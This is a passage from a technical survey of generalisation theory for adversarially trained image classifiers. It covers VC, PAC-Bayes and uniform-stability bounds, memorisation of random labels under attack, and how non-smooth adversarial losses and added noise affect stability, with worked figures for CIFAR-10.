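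The improvement comes from considering one attacked image at a time. For most new images, each trained model may misclassify some attacked version, so a single model can fail however large n is. But only a small fraction of the models misclassify any particular attacked image, so the others outvote them.

The vote takes more computation than ordinary learning, which needs only one training run. The number of runs is proportional to the dual VC dimension V*, which measures how many different patterns of answers the inputs can draw from a set of models. V* is close to V for linear classifiers but can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1. Montasser also proved that, for some classes, any such algorithm with fewer than V* runs can have a robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, no matter how much data it has.

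The guarantee is numerically weak for real networks. The VC dimension usually grows with the number of weights, so V/n is far above 1 for a network with tens of millions of weights trained on 50,000 images. The procedure also assumes that each run finds the lowest possible robust training error, which PGD training does not ensure.

### A PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the trained weights. To compute one, we add random noise to the weights and compare the resulting distribution with one chosen before seeing the data. If the network tolerates a lot of noise, the two distributions can be close and the bound is small.

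Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, proved a bound of this kind for ReLU networks with k layers of h units under ℓ2 attacks. Let b be the largest Euclidean length of an input, and let γ > 0 be a margin. With probability at least 1 − p,

robust test error ≤ robust margin error on the training set + O(√[((b + ε)²k²h ln(kh)·Φ + ln(kn/p)) / (γ²n)]).

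The margin error is the share of training examples for which some attack within the budget brings the correct class's lead over the other classes down to γ or less. Φ depends on the weight matrices W₁, …, W_k:

Φ = ∏‖Wₗ‖₂² × Σ(‖Wₗ‖_F² / ‖Wₗ‖₂²).

The spectral norm ‖Wₗ‖₂ is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input, and the Frobenius norm ‖Wₗ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights. The product of the spectral norms controls how far noise in the weights can move the output. If the noise moves the output by less than γ/4 on every input of length up to b + ε, the same limit holds at the attacker's chosen input, which is why the attack changes b to b + ε.

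CIFAR-10 images have an ℓ2 norm of at most 55.4, so with b = 55.4, an ℓ2 attack budget of ε = 0.5 makes b + ε less than 1% larger than b. An earlier bound by Farnia, Zhang and Tse had another factor that grew with ε and the spectral norms. According to *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), this factor made the bound much looser, and removing it was Xiao, Sun and Luo's main improvement. Their bound is tighter, but the attack affects it almost entirely through the weights and margins that training produces.

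The bound is also vacuous for networks of ordinary size. The sum in Φ is at least k, and no example can have a margin above √2(b + ε)∏‖Wₗ‖₂. So for any weights and any margin that a training example can reach, the square root is at least √(k³h ln(kh)/2n). With k = 10, h = 512 and n = 50,000, this minimum is 6.6 before including the unspecified constant.

Researchers can still use a vacuous bound to design training methods. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds assume independent noise in each weight. Jin and colleagues allow the noise to be correlated, which adds correlation terms to the bound. Their method, S2O, estimates the correlations from each layer's activations and penalises them during adversarial training. They report that S2O improves robustness, both alone and combined with other methods. These results support the penalty as a training technique, but they don't show that the bound explains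 the gap.

### How large a robust network must be

More data would not help if no network of practical size could represent a robust classifier. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li et al., 2022) shows that a ReLU network needs at most on the order of Nd weights to robustly fit N training examples, where d is the input dimension. But achieving low robust error on new data can take exponentially many weights in d, even when a linear classifier could separate the clean classes perfectly. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface within the input space, the number is exponential in k instead.

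Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, show how a network can fit its training set robustly with so few weights. Their construction starts with an ordinary classifier that is accurate on clean images but easy to attack. Within distance ε of each training image, it replaces the classifier's answer with that image's label. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, these labels never conflict. The new classifier resists every attack on the training images and remains accurate on clean test images, but it is still easy to attack on new images. For N training images of dimension d, the replacements take on the order of Nd extra weights, up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, Nd is about 154 million, which is within the range of network sizes that Bartoldson and colleagues trained.

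Li and Li also prove that adversarial training makes a two-layer convolutional network memorise in this way, but only for artificial data in which each input has one informative patch among noisy ones. The exponential lower bound likewise means only that some well-separated distribution requires an enormous network. CIFAR-10 is evidently not among the worst cases, since existing networks already classify most of its attacked test images correctly.

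The model capacity needed depends heavily on how smoothly the probability of each label changes with the input. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that if this probability is smooth enough, the classes are well separated and ε is small enough, there are networks with only about as many weights as training examples that fit the training set under attack and also generalise robustly. The separation is realistic, as measurements cited in the paper put CIFAR-10 images of different classes at least 0.21 apart, almost seven times the usual budget of 8/255. Shi and colleagues construct these networks mathematically but do not show that gradient descent finds them.

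### When overfitting under attack is harmless

For one family of distributions, adversarial training itself finds a good solution. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, study two clouds of data much like those of Schmidt and colleagues, but with an ℓ2 attack and a share β of labels that may be wrong. They train a two-layer network by gradient descent and assume that the attacker finds the true worst-case input at each step.

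With enough training steps, the network fits every training example under attack, including those with wrong labels. Its robust test error is still at most β plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the signal ‖μ‖ gets stronger, if ε is small enough relative to ‖μ‖. This is close to optimal, because no classifier can have a robust error below β when the wrong labels are random. Random noise vectors in very many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so the network can memorise a wrong label with little effect on its other answers. Wang, Zhang and Arora also show that no training example ever has much more influence on the gradient than another, so the few wrong labels cannot outweigh the right ones.

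The theorem requires the dimension d to be larger than a constant times n², where n is the number of training examples. It does not apply to CIFAR-10, where n² is 2.5 billion and d is 3,072. In simulations, the effect also appeared when d was smaller than n². With 100 training examples, 1,000 dimensions and 10% wrong labels, the robust training loss went to zero and the robust test error settled near 10%. Larger attack budgets and weaker signals increased the test error. Wang, Zhang and Arora see no conflict with robust overfitting on real images, because their result concerns a particular distribution and a limited budget.

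### Two training runs with the same bound

A large enough class of networks contains both a robust classifier and Li and Li's memorising classifier. Both have zero robust training error, but the memorising one fails under attack on new images. A Rademacher or VC bound applies to every classifier in the class, so it must be at least as large as the memorising classifier's generalisation gap, even if the training algorithm always finds the robust one.

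The same problem arises within a single training run. Robust overfitting raises the robust test error but leaves the architecture unchanged, so a bound for all networks with that architecture has the same complexity term before and after. Limiting the class to networks with small weights makes the bound depend on the weight norms, as the PAC-Bayes bound does through Φ. But even that bound is identical for two algorithms that produce weights with equal norms and equal training margins. None of these bounds contains the number of training steps T, the step size α or the way the attacker searches for the worst input.

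## The stability bound for ordinary training, and why it cannot see the data

Stability bounds contain the number of training steps and the step size because their proofs follow the training run. The best-known one, by Hardt and colleagues, covers ordinary training on clean images. Its main weakness is that it gives the same value for every data distribution, and the later bounds for adversarial training that build on it share this weakness.

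### Swapping a training example for a fresh one

The link between stability and generalisation starts with an exact identity that holds for any model and loss, provided all examples are independent draws from the same distribution D.

Let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be a training set and z′ another example from D. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′. The expected loss on new data is E[ℓ(A(S), z′)], because training on S never uses z′. The expected loss on the i-th training example is E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)].

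Now exchange the names of zᵢ and z′. Both are independent draws from D, so this cannot alter an average over all draws. But it turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾ and the test point zᵢ into z′, which means that

E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′)].

Each side is the loss of a model on one of its own training examples. Averaging over i and subtracting from the expected loss on new data gives

expected gap = (1/n) Σ E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′)].

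So the expected generalisation gap equals the average drop in the loss on an example when that example replaces another in the training set.

Hardt and colleagues then replace the average with a worst case. If an algorithm is γ-uniformly stable, no term in the sum can exceed γ, whatever the training set and test example, so the expected gap is at most γ. The distribution D, which enters the identity through the average E, does not affect γ, because γ is a supremum over all training sets and all examples, including those that D never produces.

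This step can make the bound much larger than the true gap. The algorithm that memorises its training examples and errs on everything else has γ = 1. Suppose that D consists of only 10,000 different images, all equally likely, and that n = 50,000. A new image is then missing from the training set with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 0.7%, so the true gap is about 0.7 percentage points. The identity gives exactly this figure, but uniform stability gives 100 points, because some possible training sets contain an image only once.

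### Two training runs that differ in one example

To bound γ for a real training method, Hardt and colleagues study stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which picks one training example at random at each step t and moves the weights against the gradient of its loss, with step size α_t. They compare two runs with the same starting weights and the same random choices, on training sets that differ in a single example. The expected distance between the two weight vectors after t steps, δ_t, starts at zero. How it can change at each step depends on whether SGD picks the example that differs.

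1. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs pick an example that they share. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth with constant β, and α_t is at most 2/β, this step cannot increase the distance.
2. With probability 1/n, they pick the example that differs. Each gradient has length at most L, so the distance grows by at most 2α_tL.

The claim in case 1 takes one line of algebra. Let u and v be the two weight vectors and g the difference between their gradients. After a step of size α, the squared distance is

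‖u − v‖² − 2α⟨g, u − v⟩ + α²‖g‖².

For a convex and β-smooth loss, ⟨g, u − v⟩ is at least ‖g‖²/β. The last two terms therefore add up to at most −α(2/β − α)‖g‖², which is not positive as long as α ≤ 2/β. With such a step size, a gradient step on the same loss does not move u and v further apart.

Putting the two cases together, δ_t grows by at most 2α_tL/n per step. Multiplying the final distance by L turns it into a change in loss, and the result is

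γ ≤ (2L²/n) Σ α_t.

Training in batches of b images does not change this, because the odd example is b times as likely to be in the batch but has only 1/b of the influence on the averaged gradient.

The bound grows with the sum of the step sizes, which can offset the benefit of a larger n. With single-example steps of constant size α, k passes through the data take kn steps, so n cancels and the bound is 2L²αk. For L = 1 and α = 0.01, it is 0.02 after one pass and reaches 1 after 50 passes, whether the training set has 50,000 images or 50 million. More data lowers the bound only if the steps are smaller or the passes fewer. In Rice and colleagues' schedule, which uses batches of 128 images, the step sizes sum to about 4,100, so the formula would give 0.17L² if it applied to their networks. For a loss between 0 and 1, this is vacuous once L exceeds 2.5.

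Smaller steps also slow the fitting of the training set. Hardt and colleagues balance the two effects for convex losses. If the starting weights are within distance D₀ of the best ones, the weights averaged over the run have an expected excess loss of at most (D₀L/√n)·√((n + 2T)/T), measured against the best possible fit to the training set. With n = 50,000 and D₀ = L = 1, the bound is 0.0077 for one pass and falls towards 0.0063 as T grows. However, the step size has to drop from 0.0026 for one pass to 0.000016 for 200 passes.

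If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least μ in every direction, each shared step shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − αμ. Old differences therefore fade, so γ is at most 2L²/(μn) however long training lasts.

### Losses that are not convex

A neural network's loss is not convex, so a step on the same example can increase the distance between two runs. Smoothness only guarantees that this distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + α_tβ per step. With a constant step size, these factors compound. For αβ = 0.001, the combined factor after a single pass through 50,000 images is about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹.

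Hardt and colleagues avoid this explosion in two ways. They require step sizes that shrink at least as fast as c/t for some constant c, and they use the fact that the two runs are identical until they meet the example that differs. The probability of meeting it within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. For a loss between 0 and 1, this gives

γ ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(β(n − 1)))·(T/t₀)^(βc),

and the best choice of t₀ leads to

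γ ≤ ((1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1))·(2cL²)^(1/(βc+1))·T^(βc/(βc+1)).

The table gives the values of the three bounds for n = 50,000 and L = 1, with single-example steps.

| Loss | Step size | After 1 pass | After 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Strongly convex, μ = 0.0005 | constant, at most 1/β | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Not convex, β = 1 | 1/t | 0.013 | 0.18 |
| Not convex, β = 10 | 1/t | 0.44 | 54 |

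Nobody trains networks with the step sizes behind the third row's encouraging bound. With steps of 1/t, the step size falls to 0.00002 after one pass, whereas Rice and colleagues keep it at 0.1 for the first hundred. The constant c must be enormous to allow for their schedule, and as c grows the bound approaches T/n, the number of passes, so it is vacuous from the second pass on. Full-batch gradient descent has no useful bound of this kind, because every step uses every example, so the two runs differ from the start.

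Hardt and colleagues also measured the distance directly by training pairs of networks, with the same random seed, on data sets that differed in one random example. On CIFAR-10, halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, as the convex formula predicts. The distance between the weights grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth, and the distance and the gap tended to rise together. On ImageNet, the weights diverged faster when the changed example came at the start of training, so the waiting time matters in practice too. These results suggest that the mechanism in the proof is realistic but that the non-convex bound is too large.

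### What random labels rule out

Better constants would not solve the problem. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. Hardt and Recht co-wrote the paper, which shows a limit of their own earlier theorem.

The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. A small version of Inception reached 100% training accuracy and 9.8% test accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. With the true labels, the same network reached 100% training accuracy and 85.8% test accuracy. Its generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones.

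Drawing an image as usual and then one of ten labels at random defines a valid distribution. A γ-uniformly stable algorithm has an expected gap of at most γ under every distribution, so γ must be at least the gap under this one, which is about 0.9 for this training procedure. Any valid bound on γ must therefore also be at least about 0.9, and the same bound applies when the labels are real and the gap is 0.14.

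The argument also works for cross-entropy, the loss that networks minimise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. When labels are random, no network can have an expected cross-entropy below ln 10, or about 2.3, on new images. Several of Zhang and colleagues' networks reached zero cross-entropy on the training set, so γ is at least about 2.3 for this loss.

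The argument applies only if the training procedure runs long enough to fit the random labels, which takes longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The procedure also must not react to the labels in some other way. Early stopping does, because with random labels it may select weights from before the network memorised them, and the gap could then be small. Random labels therefore do not rule out a useful uniform bound for training with early stopping.

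However, the conclusion is hard to avoid for networks trained to the end. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, note that if an algorithm has zero training error on every data set, no non-trivial bound on its generalisation gap can hold for all distributions, because some distributions are too noisy for anyone to predict. Instead, they suggest estimating the test error by leaving out one example at a time. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that uniform stability "ultimately cannot explain" how large networks generalise, but leaves open that a weaker, data-dependent notion might.

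### Random labels under attack

Fitting random labels is harder in adversarial training, because the network has to give each image's random label to every perturbed version of that image within the budget. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, tested whether networks can do this. They used the same Wide ResNet and ten-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 as Rice and colleagues, with the usual budget of 8/255.

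The answer depends on the training method. TRADES minimises the clean loss plus a penalty on how much the attack changes the network's predictions, and it fits random labels almost perfectly. The table gives its results with and without regularisation (weight decay and random crops and flips of the training images).

| Labels | Regularisation | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust gap |
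|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | none | 99.7% | 37.5% | 62.2 points |
| Random | none | 99.6% | 0.2% | 99.4 points |
| True | decay, crops and flips | 97.3% | 49.2% | 48.1 points |
| Random | decay, crops and flips | 69.6% | 0.2% | 69.4 points |

The robust test accuracy with random labels is far below the 10% expected from guessing. A network that has memorised arbitrary labels often changes its answer between neighbouring images, so the attacker can nearly always find one that it misclassifies.

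The argument applies fully to unregularised TRADES, since no valid uniform bound on the robust gap can be below 0.99. But the smallest possible bound is only 1.6 times the gap on real labels, compared with more than six times in ordinary training, because the robust gap on real labels is already 62 points. With regularisation, random labels only show that the bound must be at least 0.69. A bound of 0.69 would not be vacuous, though another distribution may require a larger one.

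With true labels, plain PGD training fits the training set about as well as TRADES, but with random labels it did not converge at any tested budget from 2/255 upwards, though it did at 1/255. Larger networks, a weaker one-step attack and other optimisers did not help. At 8/255 it failed even when only 80% of the labels were random. At lower noise levels, where training did converge, the gap grew steadily with the share of random labels.

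Fully random labels therefore give no information about γ for plain PGD training at the usual budget. That does not make the method stable, because the robust gap on real labels is itself a lower limit on γ, and it is 49 points in Yin and colleagues' example. Plain PGD training fails to fit random labels even though the network has enough capacity, as the success of TRADES shows. Dong and colleagues trace the failure to the gradient of the adversarial loss, which changes abruptly when the weights move only slightly. When they started with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the adversarial loss, PGD training also converged on random labels. The random-label argument therefore applies to this variant, which ends with the same objective as the plain method.

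The experiment is also evidence against some measures that do depend on the trained weights. Dong and colleagues compared networks trained on true and random labels by the product of their spectral norms divided by the margin, a measure similar to those in the PAC-Bayes bound. Some networks trained on random labels had lower values than networks trained on true ones, even though their generalisation gaps were larger. Of the four measures they tried, only the flatness of the adversarial loss around the final weights was more reliable.

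Dong and colleagues suspect that robust overfitting is a mild form of fitting noisy labels. Some training images lie so close to another class that full confidence in one label is wrong for their attacked versions. Two networks trained separately largely agreed on which training images had the highest adversarial loss, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty lies in the images rather than in a particular run. For an 18-layer ResNet, a penalty that keeps each prediction close to a running average of earlier ones reduced the drop in robust test accuracy late in training from 7.7 to 1.0 percentage points. This supports the hypothesis but does not prove it, because the penalty may also help in other ways. If the hypothesis is right, the gap depends on how many images near another class the distribution contains, which uniform stability does not take into account.

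### Bounds that hold with high probability

All the bounds so far limit the expected gap, an average over training sets in which positive and negative gaps can cancel. Someone who trains on one data set would rather know that the gap is small with, say, 95% probability. Such a guarantee is especially important when choosing the best of many training runs.

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved the classical bound in 2002. For a loss between 0 and B, replacing one training example changes the gap by at most 2γ + B/n. With n examples, a standard inequality then limits the random fluctuation of the gap to about √n times this amount. The bound is useless when γ is 1/√n or more, and 1/√n is the natural size of γ in many convex problems, where it gives the best balance between stability and fit.

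Later work removed this factor of √n in stages. Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, replaced γ√n with √γ. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, made the bound proportional to γ, apart from logarithms, and extended it to SGD with many passes on convex smooth losses. Bousquet and colleagues simplified the proof and removed one of the logarithms. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed the last factor of ln n. The √n could be removed because stability makes the contributions of different training examples almost uncorrelated, so they largely cancel, whereas the classical argument treats them as if they could all err in the same direction.

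Each bound is the sum of a γ term and a sampling term of about B√(ln(1/p)/n), where p is the probability that the bound fails. The table shows the γ term for B = 1, without constant factors. The last column uses n = 50,000, p = 0.05 and γ = 1/√n ≈ 0.0045.

| Result | Term with γ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) | γ√(n ln(1/p)) | 1.73 |
| Feldman and Vondrák (2018) | √(γ ln(1/p)) | 0.12 |
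| Feldman and Vondrák (2019) | γ ln n · ln(n/p) | 0.67 |
| Bousquet and colleagues (2019) | γ ln n · ln(1/p) | 0.14 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026) | γ ln(1/p) | 0.013 |

The constants matter at this sample size. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen give theirs explicitly: for every q ≥ 2,

(E|gap|^q)^(1/q) ≤ 33qγ + B√(2q/n).

If we set q = ln(1/p), Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, implies that the gap is at most e times the right-hand side with probability at least 1 − p. For the values in the table, this bound is 1.23, which is vacuous. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, γ would have to be below 0.00026, or about 13/n.

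Apart from such constants, there is nothing left to gain. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) had already shown that some stable algorithms have a gap of order γ + B/√n with constant probability. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, extended this to small probabilities. For any large enough n and any γ up to B, Dewasurendra constructs a γ-uniformly stable algorithm whose gap is at least a constant times

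min{B, γ ln(1/p) + B√(ln(1/p)/n)}

with probability at least p, for all p from 1/e down to an exponentially small value. This matches the upper bound. The algorithm is artificial: every label is zero, and the inputs typically have exponentially many random features, arranged so that on rare training sets one of them looks informative by chance. But uniform stability does not exclude such algorithms, so a theorem that uses only γ and B must allow for them.

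These improvements give a tighter bound on the gap for a given γ, but they do not change γ. The improved bounds hold for every distribution and depend only on γ, B, n and p. A procedure that can fit random labels has a γ of about 0.9, so the bounds are vacuous for it even on real labels. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to the earlier uniform-stability bounds for adversarial training, which contain no information about the distribution. According to Dewasurendra, a sharper guarantee for a particular training method must use something more, such as the curvature of the loss or a form of stability that depends on the data. On-average stability is one such form, but as Feldman and Vondrák point out, it limits only the expected gap and does not imply a high-probability bound.

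## Treating the adversarial loss as non-smooth

The bounds of Hardt and colleagues require a smooth loss, but the adversarial loss is generally not smooth, even when the clean loss is. Xing and colleagues therefore drop the smoothness condition. For convex losses they still get a stability bound, but it is far larger than the ordinary one.

### Where the kinks come from

Take linear regression, where the model predicts w·x and the clean loss (w·x − y)² is smooth in the weights. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the prediction by up to ε‖w‖₁ in either direction and always pushes it away from y, so the adversarial loss is

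h(w, z) = (|w·x − y| + ε‖w‖₁)².

The term ‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight crosses zero, as in the linear classifier. The term |w·x − y| adds a kink wherever the model fits an example exactly. The best attack pushes the prediction further from y, so it reverses direction when the prediction crosses y.

Suppose there is one weight, x = y = 1 and ε = 0.1, and two training runs have reached w = 1.001 and w = 0.999. On the clean loss, a step of size 0.1 reduces the distance between them from 0.002 to 0.0016. On the adversarial loss, the slopes at the two points are 0.222 and −0.182, so a step of the same size takes the weights to 0.979 and 1.017. They are now 0.038 apart, 19 times as far as before, although both runs used the same example.

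This kink is also the minimum of the adversarial loss, so training moves the weights towards it. Xing and colleagues expect something similar in networks, because once a network fits a training image almost perfectly, the loss barely changes with the input and no attack direction is clearly better than the others.

The number of kinks depends on the attack, as *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) also found. An ℓ2 attack replaces ‖w‖₁ with the Euclidean norm, which has a kink only where all the weights are zero. For logistic regression, this is the only kink in the loss, and a trained classifier is unlikely to be near it.

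### The price of a kink

The maximum of convex, L-Lipschitz functions is also convex and L-Lipschitz. So if the clean loss has these properties in the weights at every input the attacker can reach, the adversarial loss has them too. Xing and colleagues can then use a bound that Bassily and colleagues proved for convex Lipschitz losses, which doesn't require smoothness.

The proof again follows two runs with weights u and v. On a smooth convex loss, a small enough step on a shared example cannot push them apart. Without smoothness, convexity guarantees only that ⟨g, u − v⟩ is not negative, where g is the difference between the two gradients, so nothing need offset the term α²‖g‖² in the squared distance. Since each gradient has length at most L, the squared distance can grow by 4L²α² at every step, which over T steps gives a distance of 2Lα√T. Steps on the replaced example add a term proportional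 to LαT/n, as before. With the constants of Bassily and colleagues, the result is

E‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ ≤ 4L(α√T + αT/n).

The first term does not shrink with n because it comes from the examples that the two training sets share. Once the replaced example has separated the two runs, any step on a shared example can push them further apart, and more data does not make such steps rarer. For a fixed step size and k passes through the data, T = kn, so the first term grows as √(kn).

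Multiplying the distance by L gives a bound on the expected generalisation gap. The table compares this bound with the one for smooth convex losses, for n = 50,000 and L = 1.

| Training | Smooth | With kinks |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, single-example steps, α = 0.01 | 0.02 | 9.0 |
| Rice and colleagues' 200-epoch schedule | 0.17 | 80 |
| n² steps, α = n^(−3/2) | 0.009 | 0.036 |

For a loss between 0 and 1, the non-smooth bound is vacuous in the first two rows. The second row is only an illustration, since a network's loss is not convex.

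### Two and a half billion steps

The schedule in the last row restores a good rate. To fit the training set to within about 1/√n, the total step length αT must be about √n. To keep the new stability term down to 1/√n, α√T must be at most 1/√n. Dividing the first by the second gives √T ≥ n, so training needs at least about n² steps. Bassily and colleagues show that varying the step size during training does not avoid this requirement.

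For n = 50,000, this means 2.5 billion single-example steps, or 50,000 passes through the data, with a step size of about 0.00000009. Xing and colleagues call this schedule impractical. Rice and colleagues, by comparison, made 200 passes, with about 78,000 weight updates.

### How firm the lower bound is

Nor can a better proof remove the first term for all convex losses. Xing and colleagues construct a differentiable, convex clean loss, an attack budget and two neighbouring training sets for which the expected distance is at least of order

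min(1, T/n)·α√T + αT/n.

From the first full pass onwards, this lower bound matches the upper bound apart from constants. The construction adapts one by Bassily and colleagues. In theirs, all the weights start at zero, and the loss on a shared example depends only on the largest weight, and only if that weight exceeds a small threshold. Without the replaced example, the weights never move. A step on the replaced example lifts many weights just above the threshold, and each later step on a shared example lowers a different one of these weights by α. These moves are at right angles, so after k of them the distance between the two runs is about α√k. In the adversarial version, the clean loss is a smoothed form of this maximum, and the attacker singles out the weight that moves.

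This is weak evidence about real networks, which start from random weights. Bassily and colleagues point out that random initial weights would keep the runs away from the sharp region.

The construction also does not show that clean training on the same loss would be more stable. Its budget ε is smaller than the step size α, and the smoothing has to be finer than ε for the attacker to single out one weight. The slope of the clean loss therefore changes so abruptly that β is far above 1/α. Hardt and colleagues' guarantee for clean training requires α ≤ 2/β, so it does not apply here.

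An unstable algorithm can still generalise well. A single pass of SGD with step size α = 1/√n can leave two runs a constant distance apart, however large n is. Yet with a suitable step size of this order, one-pass SGD has an excess risk of order 1/√n on convex losses with kinks, which is the best possible rate. The classical proof of this bound does not use stability.

For non-convex losses with steps of at most c/t, Xing and colleagues prove a bound on the distance of order L·(T/n)^(βc/(βc+1)), where β now limits how fast the gradients change with the weights and the input together. The corresponding bound for ordinary training has T to the same power but divides by n rather than by n to that power. The adversarial bound therefore reaches order L after one pass through the data (T = n), whatever the size of the training set. Xing and colleagues see this as a reason to stop early, in line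 with Rice and colleagues' experiments, but the networks in those experiments were most robust only after about a hundred passes.

### Assuming that the attacker faces a single peak

*Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) avoids kinks by restricting the attacker's problem. It studies training in which one player minimises a loss while another maximises it. This includes adversarial training and generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator competes with a network that tries to detect generated images. Some of its results require the loss to be strongly concave in the maximiser's variable, meaning it curves downwards everywhere with curvature at least μ.

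If the loss is μ-strongly concave in the perturbed input, there is a single worst input within the budget, and it moves gradually as the weights change. The adversarial loss is then smooth, and the non-convex bound of Hardt and colleagues applies with the smoothness constant β replaced by β + β²/(2μ). With steps of 1/t, n = 50,000 and β = L = 1, the bound after one pass is 0.03 for μ = 1 but 0.84 for μ = 0.01, so it is almost useless when the loss is nearly flat around its peak, even though the assumption holds.

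Lei, Yang and colleagues (2021) object in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* that this stability analysis supports only a weaker guarantee, in which the maximiser cannot adapt to the weights that training produced. The objection matters less for adversarial training because the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each example. The adversarial loss is then an ordinary loss function of the weights and one example, so the theorem of Hardt and colleagues applies to it directly if it is smooth.

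The main problem is the assumption that the loss is strongly concave in the input. In the regression example, the squared loss curves upwards in x, so the worst input is always at one end of the allowed range and can jump to the other. A ReLU network is linear in its input within each of many small regions, and cross-entropy is a convex function of the network's outputs, so within each region the loss is convex in the input, the opposite of what the assumption requires. With smooth activations, the loss can still have several peaks within the perturbation budget, which strong concavity also rules out. Farnia and Ozdaglar acknowledge that without strong concavity the maximised loss is in general non-smooth, and that their method then gives no stability bound for training that solves the maximisation fully at each step. Xiao and colleagues derive the same smoothness result for adversarial training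 and conclude that it explains little of the poor generalisation.

### Adding noise to step around the kinks

Kinks occupy a very small part of the weight space, so a random shift of the weights will usually miss them. Xing and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the weights and the training example at each training step, compute the attack and the gradient at the noisy values, and apply the resulting update to the original weights.

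Let P be the probability that the noise fails to move the weights and the example safely away from a kink. If the attack is exact and the steps are small enough, the bound on the distance is of order

(√P + 1/√n)·α√T + (P + 1/n)·αT.

The first term can now shrink with n. But the theorem shows only that P tends to zero, and P would have to fall to about 1/n before the second term matched ordinary training. The proof covers linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, with Gaussian inputs and an ℓ2 attack. The appendix extends the regression analysis to ℓ∞ attacks, with worse constants.

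In a simulated regression with ten weights, Xing and colleagues measured the change in the gradient between steps relative to the change in the weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced the average of this ratio only from 179 to 168, but the 99.9th percentile from 323 to 234. One would expect this pattern if noise mainly prevents rare encounters with kinks.

They also trained a narrow 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, treating random crops and flips as noise in the data. The figures are averages over five runs.

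| Method and attack | Noise | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞, 8/255 | none | 75.5% | 37.1% | 38.5 points |
| | crops and flips | 50.5% | 36.2% | 14.3 points |
| | crops, flips and weight noise | 47.9% | 37.6% | 10.3 points |
| Standard, ℓ2, 0.5 | none | 97.2% | 55.5% | 41.7 points |
| | crops and flips | 72.5% | 52.7% | 19.8 points |
| | crops, flips and weight noise | 69.3% | 54.7% | 14.6 points |
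| TRADES, ℓ2, 0.5 | none | 91.4% | 51.6% | 39.9 points |
| | crops and flips | 67.6% | 57.0% | 10.6 points |
| | crops, flips and weight noise | 65.9% | 61.5% | 4.4 points |

Most of the reduction comes from crops and flips, which also reduce overfitting in clean training, where no attacker makes the loss non-smooth. In standard adversarial training, the gap shrank because the networks fitted the training images less well, while test accuracy hardly changed. Xing and colleagues say they aimed to shrink the gap, not to raise test accuracy. With TRADES, however, test accuracy rose by almost ten points, 4.5 of them from weight noise. The experiment did not measure how far apart two networks end up, so it cannot show that stability caused any of these changes.

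### Whether a more accurate attack helps

Real attacks only approximate the worst input. For an attack with error at most Δ, Xing and colleagues add a term of order L_zΔ·αT to their bound for convex losses and conclude that more accurate attacks lead to better stability. The new term does not shrink with n either. On the schedule with n² steps, αT is 224, so for L_z = 1, Δ would have to be about 1/n, or 0.00002, to keep the term at 1/√n.

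However, this is an upper bound, so it can rise while actual stability improves. For example, an attack that leaves every image unchanged has an error of up to ε, which adds L_zε·αT to the bound. But training with this attack is the same as clean training, which has a loss without kinks and a much smaller bound.

The experiments do not establish that a less accurate attack widens the generalisation gap. Xing and colleagues added random noise to the exact attack in a simulated regression. The average gap rose from 0.085 to 0.088 for ε = 0.2 and from 0.063 to 0.068 for ε = 0.4, but the standard deviation across the 100 repetitions was almost 0.2. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with a one-step attack sometimes had much larger gaps than networks trained with five-step PGD at a similar training accuracy. However, each network was tested with its own training attack, and the attack budgets ranged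 from 0.25 to 4, so the two groups differed in more than the accuracy of the attack.

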